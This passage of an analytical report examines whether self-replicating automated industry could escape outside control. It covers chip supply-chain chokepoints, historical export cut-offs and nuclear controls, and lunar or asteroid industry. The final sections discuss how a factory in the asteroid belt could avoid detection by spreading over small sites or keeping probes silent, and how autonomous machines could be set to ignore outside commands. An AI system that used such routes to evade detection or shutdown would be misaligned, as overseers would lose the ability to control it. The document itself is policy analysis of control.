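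None of these forecasts assumes full automation. Low and colleagues expect AI to help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and later perhaps with simulation and automated laboratories, but they are very uncertain how large the effect will be. A replacement time of more than ten years is a reasonable estimate for human engineers with some help from AI, but it could be a large overestimate for a country with millions of capable AI researchers.

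### How fast could chip production expand?

A country with the whole supply chain would not have to copy anyone, but its chip production would need to keep up with the rest of its industry. Estimates of how well it could keep up differ widely.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for advanced chips, on current trends | 14% | 5.3 years |
| The same, with very capable AI and robots (Samsung engineer) | 17% to 18% | 4.1 to 4.5 years |
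| AI chips until 2030, low estimate | 30% | 2.6 years |
| AI chips until 2030, high estimate | 100% | 1 year |
| Binder's automated economy | 80% to 159% | 9 months to 1.2 years |

The Samsung engineer's forecast covers only the next two or three years. Most of the chip plants that could open in that time are already under construction, so even very capable AI could do little to change the total. The engineer also calls the figure a guess. The forecast is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump in chip production, but it is weak evidence about growth over ten years.

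The figures for AI chips come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses an earlier estimate by Sevilla and colleagues. AI chip production can grow faster than total capacity by taking production away from phones and other products, but eventually someone has to build more plants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a plant typically takes three to five years to build, though it doesn't expect chip production to stop the largest AI models from growing at current rates before 2030. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the industry can expand its plants substantially in just under two years.

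In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify skilled labour as the main limit. They think this limit will probably keep the total amount of computing below 10³⁶ operations by 2034, although they consider a significant expansion plausible. Ten million chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about three million years to reach that ceiling, so the estimate rules out only the most extreme forecasts.

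The Samsung engineer also disagrees with Negele and colleagues about what the constraint is. The engineer thinks that companies could train more technicians fairly quickly, and that machines and physical trials hold production back. AI that could do skilled workers' jobs would remove the bottleneck if those workers are the constraint, but it would help much less if the constraint is trials and machine deliveries.

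Binder doubts that chips would limit growth for long, because an automated economy could build extra chip plants well in advance. If the economy grows at 0.6 a year and a chip plant takes three years to build, it would have to start about six times as many plants as its present size requires. That is a lot, but it may be feasible for a small sector.

One reader objected that money might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and that chips could become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder's argument seems strongest for an economy that already has the whole chip supply chain and has had time to adjust. It doesn't apply to a country missing part of the chain, because it can't order extra EUV machines in advance if nobody will sell it one.

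### Would older chips be enough?

Another reader asked whether Binder meant the most advanced chips or chips in general. EUV machines may be very hard to multiply, but older kinds of chip are much easier to make.

A factory mostly needs older chips. Motor controllers, power supplies and many sensors use types that companies mastered long ago. The AI that directs the robots is more demanding, but it may not need the newest chips either. Computer architects have estimated that moving from 7 nm to 3 nm speeds up typical AI work by only about 1.45 times for a chip of the same size, and moving from 12 nm to 3 nm by at most 2.9 times. An industry with 7 nm chips could therefore make up the difference with about 45% more chips, though they would use more electricity.

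Making chips without EUV also costs more. TrendForce relayed an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with perhaps only 33 per cent of the chips working. Assuming, for illustration, that 80 per cent of TSMC's chips work, each working SMIC chip would cost about 3.6 times as much. That is a serious disadvantage for a company selling phones, but an automated economy could probably absorb it, since the one in Binder's model still grew fast when computers and robots cost ten times as much.

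An industry could also start with chips it already had. Binder's figures, which are very uncertain, suggest that a million AI chips could do the work of about 16 million people. The chips would eventually wear out, but a country might be able to run a large automated industry for years without buying more.

Self-replication therefore probably doesn't require EUV machines, but it might require immersion machines. The 90 nm machines that China already makes could print chips for motors, but running AI on such chips would probably use far too much electricity. To stop a rival's industry from copying itself, a government would have to restrict immersion machines, their components and the photoresist, as well as EUV machines.

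Controls on EUV could still limit the target's best AI. CSIS argues that China can assemble enough chips to match today's largest training runs, but that this will stop working once a single model needs millions of them. It also warns that China may find a way around EUV instead of copying it, much as Chinese carmakers became leaders in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines. Self-replicating industry would offer a cruder way around EUV, because its owner could build many more chip plants and power stations and make up for worse chips by using more of them.

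### Quartz and magnets

Some inputs are chokepoints because of geology or where an industry was built, rather than the complexity of a machine. High-purity quartz is scarce because few known deposits are clean enough, and rare-earth magnets are scarce because one country built most of the industry. The replacement times in the table are rough, and none assumes full automation.

| Input | Who controls it | Why it is hard to make | Likely replacement time |
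|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML and its suppliers | Extreme precision, specialised suppliers and years of trials | More than a decade |
| Immersion machines | Mainly ASML | Precise optics and reliable high-volume operation | About two to ten years for China |
| High-purity quartz | Mainly two companies mining at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | Few deposits are pure enough, and purification is difficult | Probably a few years, using other deposits or synthetic quartz |
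| Rare-earth magnets | China, which makes about 90 per cent | Separating similar metals takes many chemical steps | A few years for a magnet plant, often longer for new mines |

Chipmakers need high-purity quartz because silicon crystals grow from molten silicon held in quartz crucibles, and impurities in the crucible can spoil the crystal. Older chips need it too, so an industry couldn't avoid the problem by giving up EUV. But it could easily stockpile quartz, make synthetic quartz from purified chemicals at a higher price, or search for other deposits. China announced in 2025 that it had found some of its own.

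Rare-earth magnets make electric motors small and powerful, which is useful in a robot's joints. The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on China for these magnets, and in July 2025 the American company MP Materials announced a large new magnet plant that it expected to start commissioning in 2028. A country without rare-earth magnets could still build robots using motors with iron-based magnets, or with electromagnets alone, though the robots would be heavier and less efficient.

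## How long did earlier cut-offs of essential inputs hold?

Replacement times for lithography machines are still forecasts, but those for some other essential inputs are known from past cut-offs. In the best-known cases, the country that lost the input kept going and had useful relief from the shortage within about two years. Controls on nuclear technology have held back some states for much longer, though inspections and politics accounted for much of the delay.

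| Input | Who cut it off | Time to useful relief | Where relief came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrates for Germany, 1914 | Britain, by naval blockade | About nine months for explosives | Captured stocks, then new production |
| Natural rubber for the United States, 1942 | Japan, by conquest | About two years | Stocks and rationing, then synthetic rubber |
| Ball bearings for Germany, 1943 | The Allies, by bombing | Almost immediate, though output took about a year to recover | Stocks, rationing and redesign |
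| Rare earths for Japan, 2010 | China, by an unannounced embargo | About two years for common types, 15 for some others | Stocks, smuggling and lower use, then an Australian supplier |

### Nitrates and rubber

Before the First World War, Germany imported from Chile most of the nitrates it needed for explosives and fertiliser. Britain's blockade ended those shipments in August 1914. Germany had planned for a short war and had only a few months' supply, although its army soon captured more in the port of Antwerp.

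By then the chemical company BASF was already making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber had demonstrated the reaction in a laboratory in 1909, and Carl Bosch had turned it into an industrial process by 1913, when the first plant opened at Oppau. In September 1914, BASF agreed to add a plant to convert ammonia into nitrate. That plant started production in May 1915, and a much larger ammonia works followed at Leuna in 1917. Coke ovens and an older chemical process supplied much of the rest.

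Germany's replacement time was nine months counted from the blockade, but nearly six years counted from Haber's experiment. If the blockade had begun in 1909, Germany would have had to develop the process during the war.

The new plants also didn't produce enough nitrates for both the army and farmers. The army took nitrates that farmers would have used as fertiliser, along with their horses, machinery and young men. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, a survey of three centuries of cases, report that Germany lost three to five times as much food from its own farms as from imports. So Germany kept its army supplied with nitrates partly at the expense of civilians, many of whom went hungry.

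The United States lost about 90 per cent of its natural rubber supply when Japan conquered South-East Asia in early 1942. It had roughly a year's worth in stock. The government rationed tyres almost at once, and later rationed petrol nationwide, mainly to reduce tyre wear.

American synthetic rubber production rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, more than the country used in a year before the war. Here too, much of the learning had already been done. German chemists had developed the main type of synthetic rubber around 1930, and American companies had acquired some of the patents. Much of the early output used an ingredient made from grain alcohol, because the plants that made it from petroleum took longer to finish.

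### How fast wartime production grew

Denain and Rivière compared production surges, including synthetic rubber's, to judge how quickly robot output might grow. The table gives the factor by which yearly output multiplied before and after each shock. The last column converts the post-shock factor into a doubling time.

| Product | Before the shock | After the shock | Doubling time after the shock |
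|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |

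The figure for drones looks too low. Denain and Rivière also write that production of these drones grew from the output of small workshops to over 2 million a year. At 32 per cent growth, that would take far longer than the war has lasted. The multiplier may cover a wider class of drones.

Output of several of these products doubled faster than the automated economy in Binder's model, which doubles in about a year. But each was a single product, so governments could make more of it by taking factories, steel and workers from the rest of the economy, as when American car plants switched to military vehicles. This isn't possible when the whole economy has to double at once.

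The surges also mostly measure how fast a country can increase production of something it already knows how to make. They are weak evidence of how long it takes to learn to make something new. Even so, Denain and Rivière estimate that building the synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, with plenty of government money and the urgency of a war.

### Ball bearings, and why few inputs are indispensable

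In 1943, about half of Germany's ball bearings came from factories around the town of Schweinfurt. Tanks, aircraft and most other machines needed bearings, so American planners expected that destroying the factories would halt war production. Bombers attacked in August and October, doing severe damage but suffering very heavy losses.

German war production continued to rise despite the attacks on bearing plants. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks "had any measurable effect on essential war production", according to *Free exchange*, an economics column in *The Economist*. Manufacturers had large stocks of bearings, redesigned some machines to use fewer or simpler ones, and bought more from Sweden. Bearing production took until about the autumn of 1944 to recover, and by then the government had spread it over many sites.

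The Allies made this easier by not attacking Schweinfurt again until February 1944. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later claimed that repeated raids on all the bearing factories would have stopped arms production within months. His claim is hard to judge because the Allies never tried this.

The economist Mancur Olson used Schweinfurt to make a general argument about wartime shortages. A country rarely uses all of an essential input for essential purposes. If half the supply disappears, the country gives up the least important uses first, so the damage is much smaller than the input's importance would suggest. Germany needed bearings for aircraft engines but could do without them in many other places.

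Olson found the same pattern in Britain's food supply during the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. Britain was harder to starve than its dependence on imports suggested. It imported more of its food than any other European power, but as Broadberry and Harrison explain, a rich industrial country had spare land to return to farming and spare workers to farm it. It also had far more ships than it needed for essential goods, because in peacetime they carried so many other things.

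This is a good reason to be sceptical when someone calls an input indispensable, but it applies best to a partial loss. A country with half its usual supply of bearings can choose where to use them. Rationing doesn't help a country that has never had an EUV machine.

Each adjustment to a shortage also requires some sacrifice. In Broadberry and Harrison's version of the theory, a country that loses an input first uses up stocks and drops the uses it will miss least. If the cut-off continues, further savings are harder, and civilians bear most of the burden. The cut-off seems to have little effect for a long time, until people have nothing left to give up. Germany and Japan both reached that point by 1945, although military defeat makes it impossible to say how much the shortages contributed.

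Preparing for a cut-off can make the remaining imports more critical. In the 1930s, Germany, Italy and Japan tried to become self-sufficient and cut their imports considerably. They stopped importing what was easiest to replace and still imported mostly oil, good iron ore and other materials they couldn't produce at home at a reasonable price, so losing another tonne of imports hurt more than before. Similarly, an industry that went from 90 to 99 per cent closure would import very little but need nearly all of it.

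### Japan's rare earths, in 2010 and again in 2026

In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near islands that both countries claim. China, which supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's rare earths, responded by holding back exports of them. It never announced an embargo. Japanese companies and officials believed there was one, but the political scientist Iain Johnston has questioned this, since Japanese customs data show no clear pattern.

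The restriction on rare earths lasted about two months, and Japanese industry had little trouble surviving it because companies had stocks and some material still got through. Japan used so little of these metals that part of one small ship's cargo could meet a substantial fraction of normal demand, which made smuggling fairly easy. One Japanese producer had a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories, from which it could recover rare earths. Its customers asked it to store two years' worth rather than use the waste.

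Manufacturers also found ways to use less of the restricted inputs. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, an economic study of China's restrictions, argues that such restrictions can prompt so much innovation abroad that they end up helping the industries they were meant to harm.

New production took longer. Davis and Notoya's *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* describes a Japanese support package worth just over $1 billion. In 2011, a government agency and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million to Lynas, an Australian miner that was struggling to finance a refinery in Malaysia. Local opposition and lawsuits delayed the refinery for months, but Sojitz received its first large shipments in 2012. By late 2025, Japan's dependence on China had fallen to between 60 and 70 per cent. Caixin Global's *After China Curbs, Japan Secures 75% of Lynas Heavy Rare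 Earths* (2026) gives a figure of 58 per cent for 2024.

These averages hide a gap in the supply of heavier rare earths outside China. Magnets need small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to keep working when they get hot. Lynas first produced dysprosium commercially in May 2025, and according to Caixin Global, no company outside China had done so before.

After a dispute over Taiwan in November 2025, China tested Japan's preparations by stopping nearly all exports of several heavy rare earths and gallium to the country. Reuters' *China cuts Japan off from some materials amid diplomatic spat* (2026) reports that Lynas produced 8 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in the first quarter of 2026. China had been sending Japan about 14 tonnes a month. If Japan gets three-quarters of Lynas's output, as the March agreement provides, that would replace about a seventh of the lost imports.

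Stockpiles and lower use seem to have covered much of the shortfall at first. In May, the components maker TDK told Reuters that it expected no major impact, but the magnet maker Shin-Etsu had reportedly stopped taking orders for magnets containing dysprosium. By July the shortage was starting to affect the wider economy, according to *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026). In August, the pricing agency Argus estimated that manufacturers could get only about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed. It expected the shortage to last until at least 2027, because the alternative projects that Japan was funding were still one to two years from large-scale production (summarised in Caixin Global's *Japan Faces Heavy Rare Earth Shortage as China Curbs Supply*, 2026).

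Yttrium, used in chipmaking equipment and aircraft engines, has been even scarcer. China shipped 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes in the same period of 2025. Sputnik's *中國1至9月稀土釔對日出口驟減98%* (2026), relaying a report by Japan's Kyodo news agency, adds that China's total exports fell by only 26 per cent and that Germany and South Korea received more. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Japan would run out within months, which the Japanese government denied.

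China still sells finished magnets in normal quantities, which leaves one large gap in these controls. Sanderson (2026), in a paper for the British think tank RUSI, argues that China prefers this because it earns more from magnets than from raw materials and its customers remain dependent. Japanese magnet makers still need Japanese dysprosium, but Japanese carmakers don't if they can buy Chinese magnets.

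What happened in 2026 suggests that the 2010 embargo on rare earths was too short to show whether such controls work, although the usual lesson drawn from it is that they don't. Japan had 15 years' warning, a rich economy and a known chemical process, and it still hadn't replaced the hardest few metals. One reason is that nobody wanted to pay for it. Chinese refineries are much cheaper, and Kosuke Uemura, the chief executive of Sojitz, told Davis and Notoya that the cost gap was "absolutely unbridgeable" without public support. A country at war would presumably have moved faster.

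### Nuclear controls

Few supply-side controls have lasted as long as those on nuclear materials and the equipment for making them. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. The rate fell from about one every four years to one in 24 years, even though the technology aged and more countries could afford it.

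When many countries compete to sell nuclear technology, a buyer can use rival offers to get better terms, including weaker restrictions on use. Gheorghe credits the United States and the Soviet Union with stopping this by limiting what other suppliers could sell and by demanding safeguards, which are inspections and records that show whether civilian material stays in civilian use.

The controls developed slowly, and often after a failure:

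- 1974: India tested a nuclear device, having used foreign help for its civilian programme.
- 1975: The main exporters held the first meeting of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.
- 1978 to 1991: The group did not meet, largely because France would not make sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites.
- 1991: Inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme that relied on goods with civilian uses. The group then extended its controls to such goods.
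- 1995: Suppliers made full inspection a condition of sale to states without nuclear weapons.
- 2008: The group exempted India from that condition.

The last three dates come from a Carnegie Endowment (2013) history of the group. The long gap in meetings had consequences. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying useful equipment that no export list covered, but coordinating a response with other suppliers took several years. Pakistan could build a bomb by the late 1980s. Libya, which also bought from smugglers, tried for about three decades and gave up in 2003.

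Researchers disagree about how much scarcity affected the overall record. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* notes that states diverted foreign civilian supplies to weapons in the known cases of proliferation, and treats all of these as failures of export control, which would mean tighter controls could have helped. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues nearly the opposite in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He studied the history of gas centrifuges, which most recent programmes have used to enrich uranium, and concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s and that today's controls would not have stopped the programmes he examined.

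More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, according to an interview with Kemp in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Most of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Scarcity can't be the reason, because they had already overcome it. Kemp thinks they valued good relations with other countries more, faced no threat that seemed to require a bomb, or were content to know that they could build one. For Libya and perhaps Iraq, he thinks the main obstacle was that their institutions were bad at running a research programme, a weakness that export controls made worse.

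Both accounts could be right about different countries. Controls probably mattered most for states that had to import essential inputs, and much less for industrial states, which held back for political reasons.

The effect of inspection is harder to separate from that of scarcity, because suppliers used scarcity to obtain inspection. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that members require safeguards as a condition of supply, so a state that wants to buy a reactor has to admit inspectors. Inspection also guards against diversion by a state that already has the material, which scarcity can't do. Most of the industrial states on Kemp's list already had the material, so for them inspection must have contributed more than scarcity did, even if politics contributed more than either.

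Inspection also failed in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspectors. They visited declared sites while a secret nuclear programme continued elsewhere. Inspectors dismantled that programme only after Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to give them much wider access. This fits Broadberry and Harrison's main finding that economic pressure has rarely worked without military force or a credible threat of it.

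### How well do these cases fit an automated industry?

The wartime cases are skewed towards countries that were likely to cope. Germany and the United States were among the most industrialised countries, with excellent chemists and large civilian economies they could draw on. Broadberry and Harrison find that richer and more diversified economies generally withstand cut-offs better, and they complain of a "Germany bias" in what people think they know about economic warfare.

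Japan in the Second World War did much worse. When the United States cut off its oil in 1941, Japan seized oilfields in South-East Asia, but American submarines then sank the ships carrying the oil home. Japan's attempts to make fuel from coal produced little. Broadberry and Harrison judge that this blockade did far more economic damage than either blockade of Germany. A controller that could physically stop every alternative would probably do better than the history of export bans suggests.

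People also tend to remember the cut-offs that failed. A bombed factory that recovers within a year makes a good story, while a government that gives up on a technology because nobody will sell it the equipment may leave no record. Even in well-documented cases, successes are harder to identify than failures. When a country carries on despite sanctions, the failure is obvious, but when a country under blockade loses a war, historians can't easily separate the effects of the blockade from those of the fighting.

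The replacement times in the table are also short because the targets already knew how to make a substitute, or could learn from someone who did. China, by contrast, is still learning to make EUV machines. Capable AI might shorten the learning, but these cases provide no evidence about that.

None of these cut-offs involved an industry that was doubling every year, either. Rationing would delay a shortage for much less time in such an industry. Suppose a country has a fixed supply of some part, and nine-tenths of its use of that part is inessential. If its industry stays the same size, it can manage indefinitely on a tenth of the supply. But if its industry doubles every year, essential uses alone will need the whole supply in a little over three years.

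An industry that reinvests everything would also have few consumers whose share it could take, but it could sacrifice its own expansion. If it grows at 0.6 a year and a tenth of its machinery wears out each year, then six-sevenths of the machinery it builds is for growth and one-seventh is for replacement. It could therefore lose six-sevenths of an essential import before it began to shrink, though by then it would have stopped growing. Someone looking for idle factories would conclude, as people did after Schweinfurt, that the cut-off had failed, but a controller who mainly feared the growth might be satisfied.

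## Could industry on the Moon or asteroids escape control from Earth?

Cutting off supplies has tended to work best when the controller could physically block every alternative source. That would be harder on the Moon or in the asteroid belt, where raw materials are abundant and nobody lives nearby. But industry there would have to start with machines from Earth, and in the most detailed recent plan it would import chips for about ten years. Control from Earth would probably last through that period and could be lost afterwards.

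### Starting with crude machines

NASA's 1980 design called for a 100-tonne seed that could copy itself from the start. Philip Metzger, then a physicist at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, thought a much smaller shipment would be enough. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello et al., 2016) proposes landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines couldn't copy themselves. They would build larger, cruder machines, which would build better ones, and lunar industry would advance from roughly eighteenth-century technology to today's. Earth would supply the knowledge throughout, and would send missing parts until lunar industry could make them.

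The first shipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together the printers produce 4 kilograms of parts an hour. The first lunar alloys would be poor, so the second generation of machines would have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. By the fourth generation, the machines would no longer need the extra weight.

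| Generation | Who directs the robots | What the industry can make | What electronics it imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, by remote control | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | People, by remote control | The same, in larger amounts | Boxed electronics |
| 2.5 | People, by remote control | Also plastics, rubber and crude electrical components | Boxed electronics |
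| 3 | People, with trials of autonomy | Also more chemicals, simple fabrics and circuit boards | Chips (10% of all electronics) |
| 4 | Robots, under close supervision | Also advanced materials and lithography machines | Chips (5%) |
| 5 | Robots, under loose supervision | Also chips, robots and spacecraft | 1% |
| 6 | Robots, almost alone | Everything | None |

A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so tightening a screw by remote control is awkward. Metzger and colleagues propose that the operator work in a simulation of the site while the robot on the Moon copies the operator's movements as closely as it can. This method requires more operators as the industry grows, and it wouldn't work in the asteroid belt, where the delay is far longer. The robots therefore have to become more independent with each generation.

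The fifth generation would build six spacecraft to carry 72 tonnes of machines and robots to the asteroid belt and start a second industry there. The ships would burn about 1,400 tonnes of propellant made from lunar ice. Because the Moon's ice is limited, the plan calls for moving the centre of industry to the asteroids as soon as possible.

The lunar industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots if it imports 12 tonnes from Earth, and with as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots if it imports 41 tonnes. In the 12-tonne version, the machines work at half speed on average, and the industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make its own chips. The 41-tonne version needs more imports because it grows while it still depends on Earth.

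### What the result depends on

The model is a spreadsheet, and Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough. They varied the main assumptions to see which ones mattered.

| Assumption | Main case | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each 3D printer | 0.5 kg an hour | About 0.1 kg an hour, as for commercial printers at the time | Each generation takes up to 10 years instead of 2 |
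| Share of the time with solar power | 70% | 40% | Growth falls by more than a factor of ten |
| Speed at which robots assemble machines | As estimated | Three times slower | Earth has to send 83 tonnes instead of 41 |
| Speed at which robots assemble machines | As estimated | Three times faster | Earth has to send about 12 tonnes |
| Chips | Made on the Moon from generation 5 | Always imported | Shipments from Earth grow exponentially |

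Modest changes have large effects because they compound. An industry with power 40 per cent of the time instead of 70 builds four-sevenths as much in each generation, so after six generations it would be about 29 times smaller. Location is therefore important, because only a few ridges near the lunar poles get sunlight for most of the month, while most of the surface is dark for two weeks at a time.

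Printer speed is probably the easiest of these problems to solve, since the robots could print moulds and cast most of the parts in metal. Closure is much harder, and the model doesn't test it. The spreadsheet takes the electronics percentages in the first table as given, so it only estimates how much Earth would have to send if the Moon could make chips on that schedule.

Metzger and colleagues argue that robots with better hands and eyes will eventually build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. But people on Earth have thousands of specialised suppliers. The plan requires only basic lithography at first, which makes the early stages easier, but basic chips might not be able to run the AI that replaces the human operators. If the industry missed its targets for making electronics, it would have to grow more slowly or keep importing them.

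Metzger and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $0.5 billion to launch enough mass into low Earth orbit to land 12 tonnes on the Moon. This excludes the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators, which could be far larger.

### What the Moon and asteroids are made of

Lunar soil is mostly oxygen, silicon and common metals. It contains very little hydrogen, carbon or nitrogen, which plastics and many industrial chemicals need, so the 1980 team had to ration hydrogen. Spacecraft have since found ice in craters near the poles that sunlight never reaches. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into one of these craters. The material it threw up was about 5 per cent water and also contained compounds of carbon and nitrogen. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the Moon has every element that industry needs.

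| Source | Plentiful | Scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar soil | Oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium, calcium, magnesium, titanium | Hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, copper, chlorine |
| Lunar polar ice | Water, with some carbon and nitrogen compounds | Metals; the ice itself is also limited |
| Carbon-rich (C-type) asteroids | Water bound in clay, carbon, silicates | Large pieces of metal |
| Stony (S-type) asteroids | Silicates, magnesium, some iron and nickel | Water, carbon |
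| Metallic (M-type) asteroids | Iron, nickel, cobalt, traces of platinum metals | Water, carbon, often silicon |

Roughly three-quarters of known asteroids are carbon-rich. Astronomers infer most of these compositions from reflected light, so individual asteroids may turn out to be different. No single type supplies everything an industry would need, so an industry in the belt would probably have to carry materials between asteroids. Sunlight there is only about a seventh as strong as at Earth, so it would also need larger solar panels to produce the same power.

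On Earth, hot water moving through rock has concentrated copper and many other metals into ores worth mining. The Moon has been too dry for this, so a metal can be present there without forming an ore. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting*, Ellery proposes substitutes, such as nickel wires instead of copper ones and silicone instead of rubber and oil. Silicone still contains carbon, so the design uses as little of it as possible.

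Electronics would be the last import because they weigh so little and take so much equipment to make. They account for about 390 kilograms of the 7.7 tonnes in Metzger's first shipment, or 5 per cent. At that ratio, a 40,000-tonne industry would contain about 2,000 tonnes of electronics. Importing all of them would be very expensive, but importing 1 per cent would mean shipping only 20 tonnes.

### Twenty doublings

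A 100-tonne seed would have to double 20 times, growing about a millionfold, to reach 100 million tonnes, which is about a twentieth of the world's annual steel output. The last column of the table assumes a closure ratio of 99.9 per cent and ignores wear.

| Doublings | Size (tonnes) | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every five years | Imported parts needed for the next doubling (tonnes) |
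|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 5 | 25 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 102,000 | 10 | 50 | 102 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 15 | 75 | 3,300 |
| 20 | 105 million | 20 | 100 | 105,000 |

If the industry doubles every year, it would reach full size 20 years after the seed landed. If it doubles every five years, the same growth would take a century, giving governments decades to react. In both cases, the industry would spend half that time below about 100,000 tonnes, when it would still be too small to matter economically.

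Some advocates expect faster growth. Metzger and colleagues assume the industry could triple every year once it was running well, completing 20 doublings in under 13 years. Ellery calculates that one machine on the Moon could become about a million in six years, with a new generation every six months. His figure requires each machine to build two copies per generation. If each built only one, there would be about 4,000 machines after six years.

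### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The main law on industry in space is the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967 and binding on all the major space powers. Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Companies need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state, and this requirement would apply to a lunar factory.

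The treaty leaves the method of supervision to each government. In the United States, one agency licenses launches and another licenses radio frequencies, but as of 2025 no agency had clear responsibility for activities such as mining. Radio licences still give the government some leverage. AstroForge, a California company that wants to mine asteroids, announced in October 2024 that the Federal Communications Commission had approved its licence for deep-space radio, the first for a commercial company.

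Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. The Antarctic Treaty is much stricter, since it lets observers enter any station at any time. Visitors in space must also provide their own transport, and a host in the asteroid belt would usually detect their approach months ahead.

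The article clearly covers a base on a large asteroid such as Ceres. Several other cases are less clear:

- The treaty doesn't define a celestial body, so lawyers could dispute whether the term includes a boulder that a company tows away or consumes entirely.
- A factory floating beside an asteroid is not obviously "on" it.
- Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over objects that it has launched and registered, but nobody launched a robot that other robots built in space. The state would presumably still be responsible for it under Article VI.
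- Governments disagree about mining rights. Article II bars states from claiming territory in space, but the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own what they extract.

The treaty does not limit how large an industry can grow or forbid it to copy itself. It sets up no inspectorate, imposes no penalty for refusing a visit, and lets a state withdraw with a year's notice. The rules would probably work reasonably well against a company whose government wanted to restrain it, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted the industry for itself.

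### Could anyone find a hidden factory?

A hidden factory on the Moon seems unlikely. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph objects less than a metre across, and warm machinery would stand out during the lunar night, when the ground cools to about −170°C. Burying the factory wouldn't help much, because the factory would still have to release its heat.

Industry would be easier to hide in the asteroid belt. The 1980 seed would have used about 2 megawatts, or 20 kilowatts per tonne. In the belt, a 100-tonne seed would need a square of solar panels about 200 metres on a side to generate that much power, assuming the panels convert a quarter of the sunlight. Most surveys would miss an object that small. After four or five doublings, the industry would weigh 2,000 tonnes and its panels would intercept as much sunlight as an asteroid a kilometre wide, which new survey telescopes can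 find. At 100,000 tonnes, its panels would intercept as much as an asteroid about 7 kilometres wide.

These figures are rough, and finding an object is easier than recognising it as a factory. The belt has more than a million asteroids over a kilometre wide. But an asteroid whose heat output doubled every year would attract attention, and so would ships travelling between several asteroids. An operator could make each site fainter by spreading the industry over many small ones, but that would increase the traffic between them.

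Departures from Earth or the Moon are easier to spot. Satellites that watch for missiles also detect rocket launches, and a convoy burning 1,400 tonnes of propellant would be hard to disguise. Radio signals can also reveal a spacecraft. After AstroForge lost touch with its Odin probe in February 2025, a network of amateurs who weren't looking for it picked up a 13-second signal. According to Gialich's *Earning the Learnings*, confirming the signal's source took hours. The company struggled to find the probe at less than the Moon's distance, although it knew roughly where to point its antennas. A probe that stayed silent on purpose would be much harder to follow.

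### Could anyone stop it?

Even a government that spotted a factory in the asteroid belt might take years to reach it. China's Tianwen-2 probe left in May 2025 and reached a small asteroid near Earth in July 2026, according to *China Asteroid Explorer Snags Samples* (David, 2026). NASA's Psyche probe, which left in October 2023 for the more distant asteroid belt, should reach the metallic asteroid it is named after in 2029. During a journey that long, an industry that doubled every year would grow more than fiftyfold, while one that doubled every five years would grow to a little more than twice its size.

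Radio is faster, but it gives a controller only limited power. A message to Ceres and back takes between about half an hour and an hour, which is fast enough to order a shutdown, if the machines obey, but far too slow to steer robots. An industry in the belt would therefore have to be autonomous anyway, and its owner could make it ignore outside commands. AstroForge plans a mission in 2027 that would take no commands from the ground after leaving its rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

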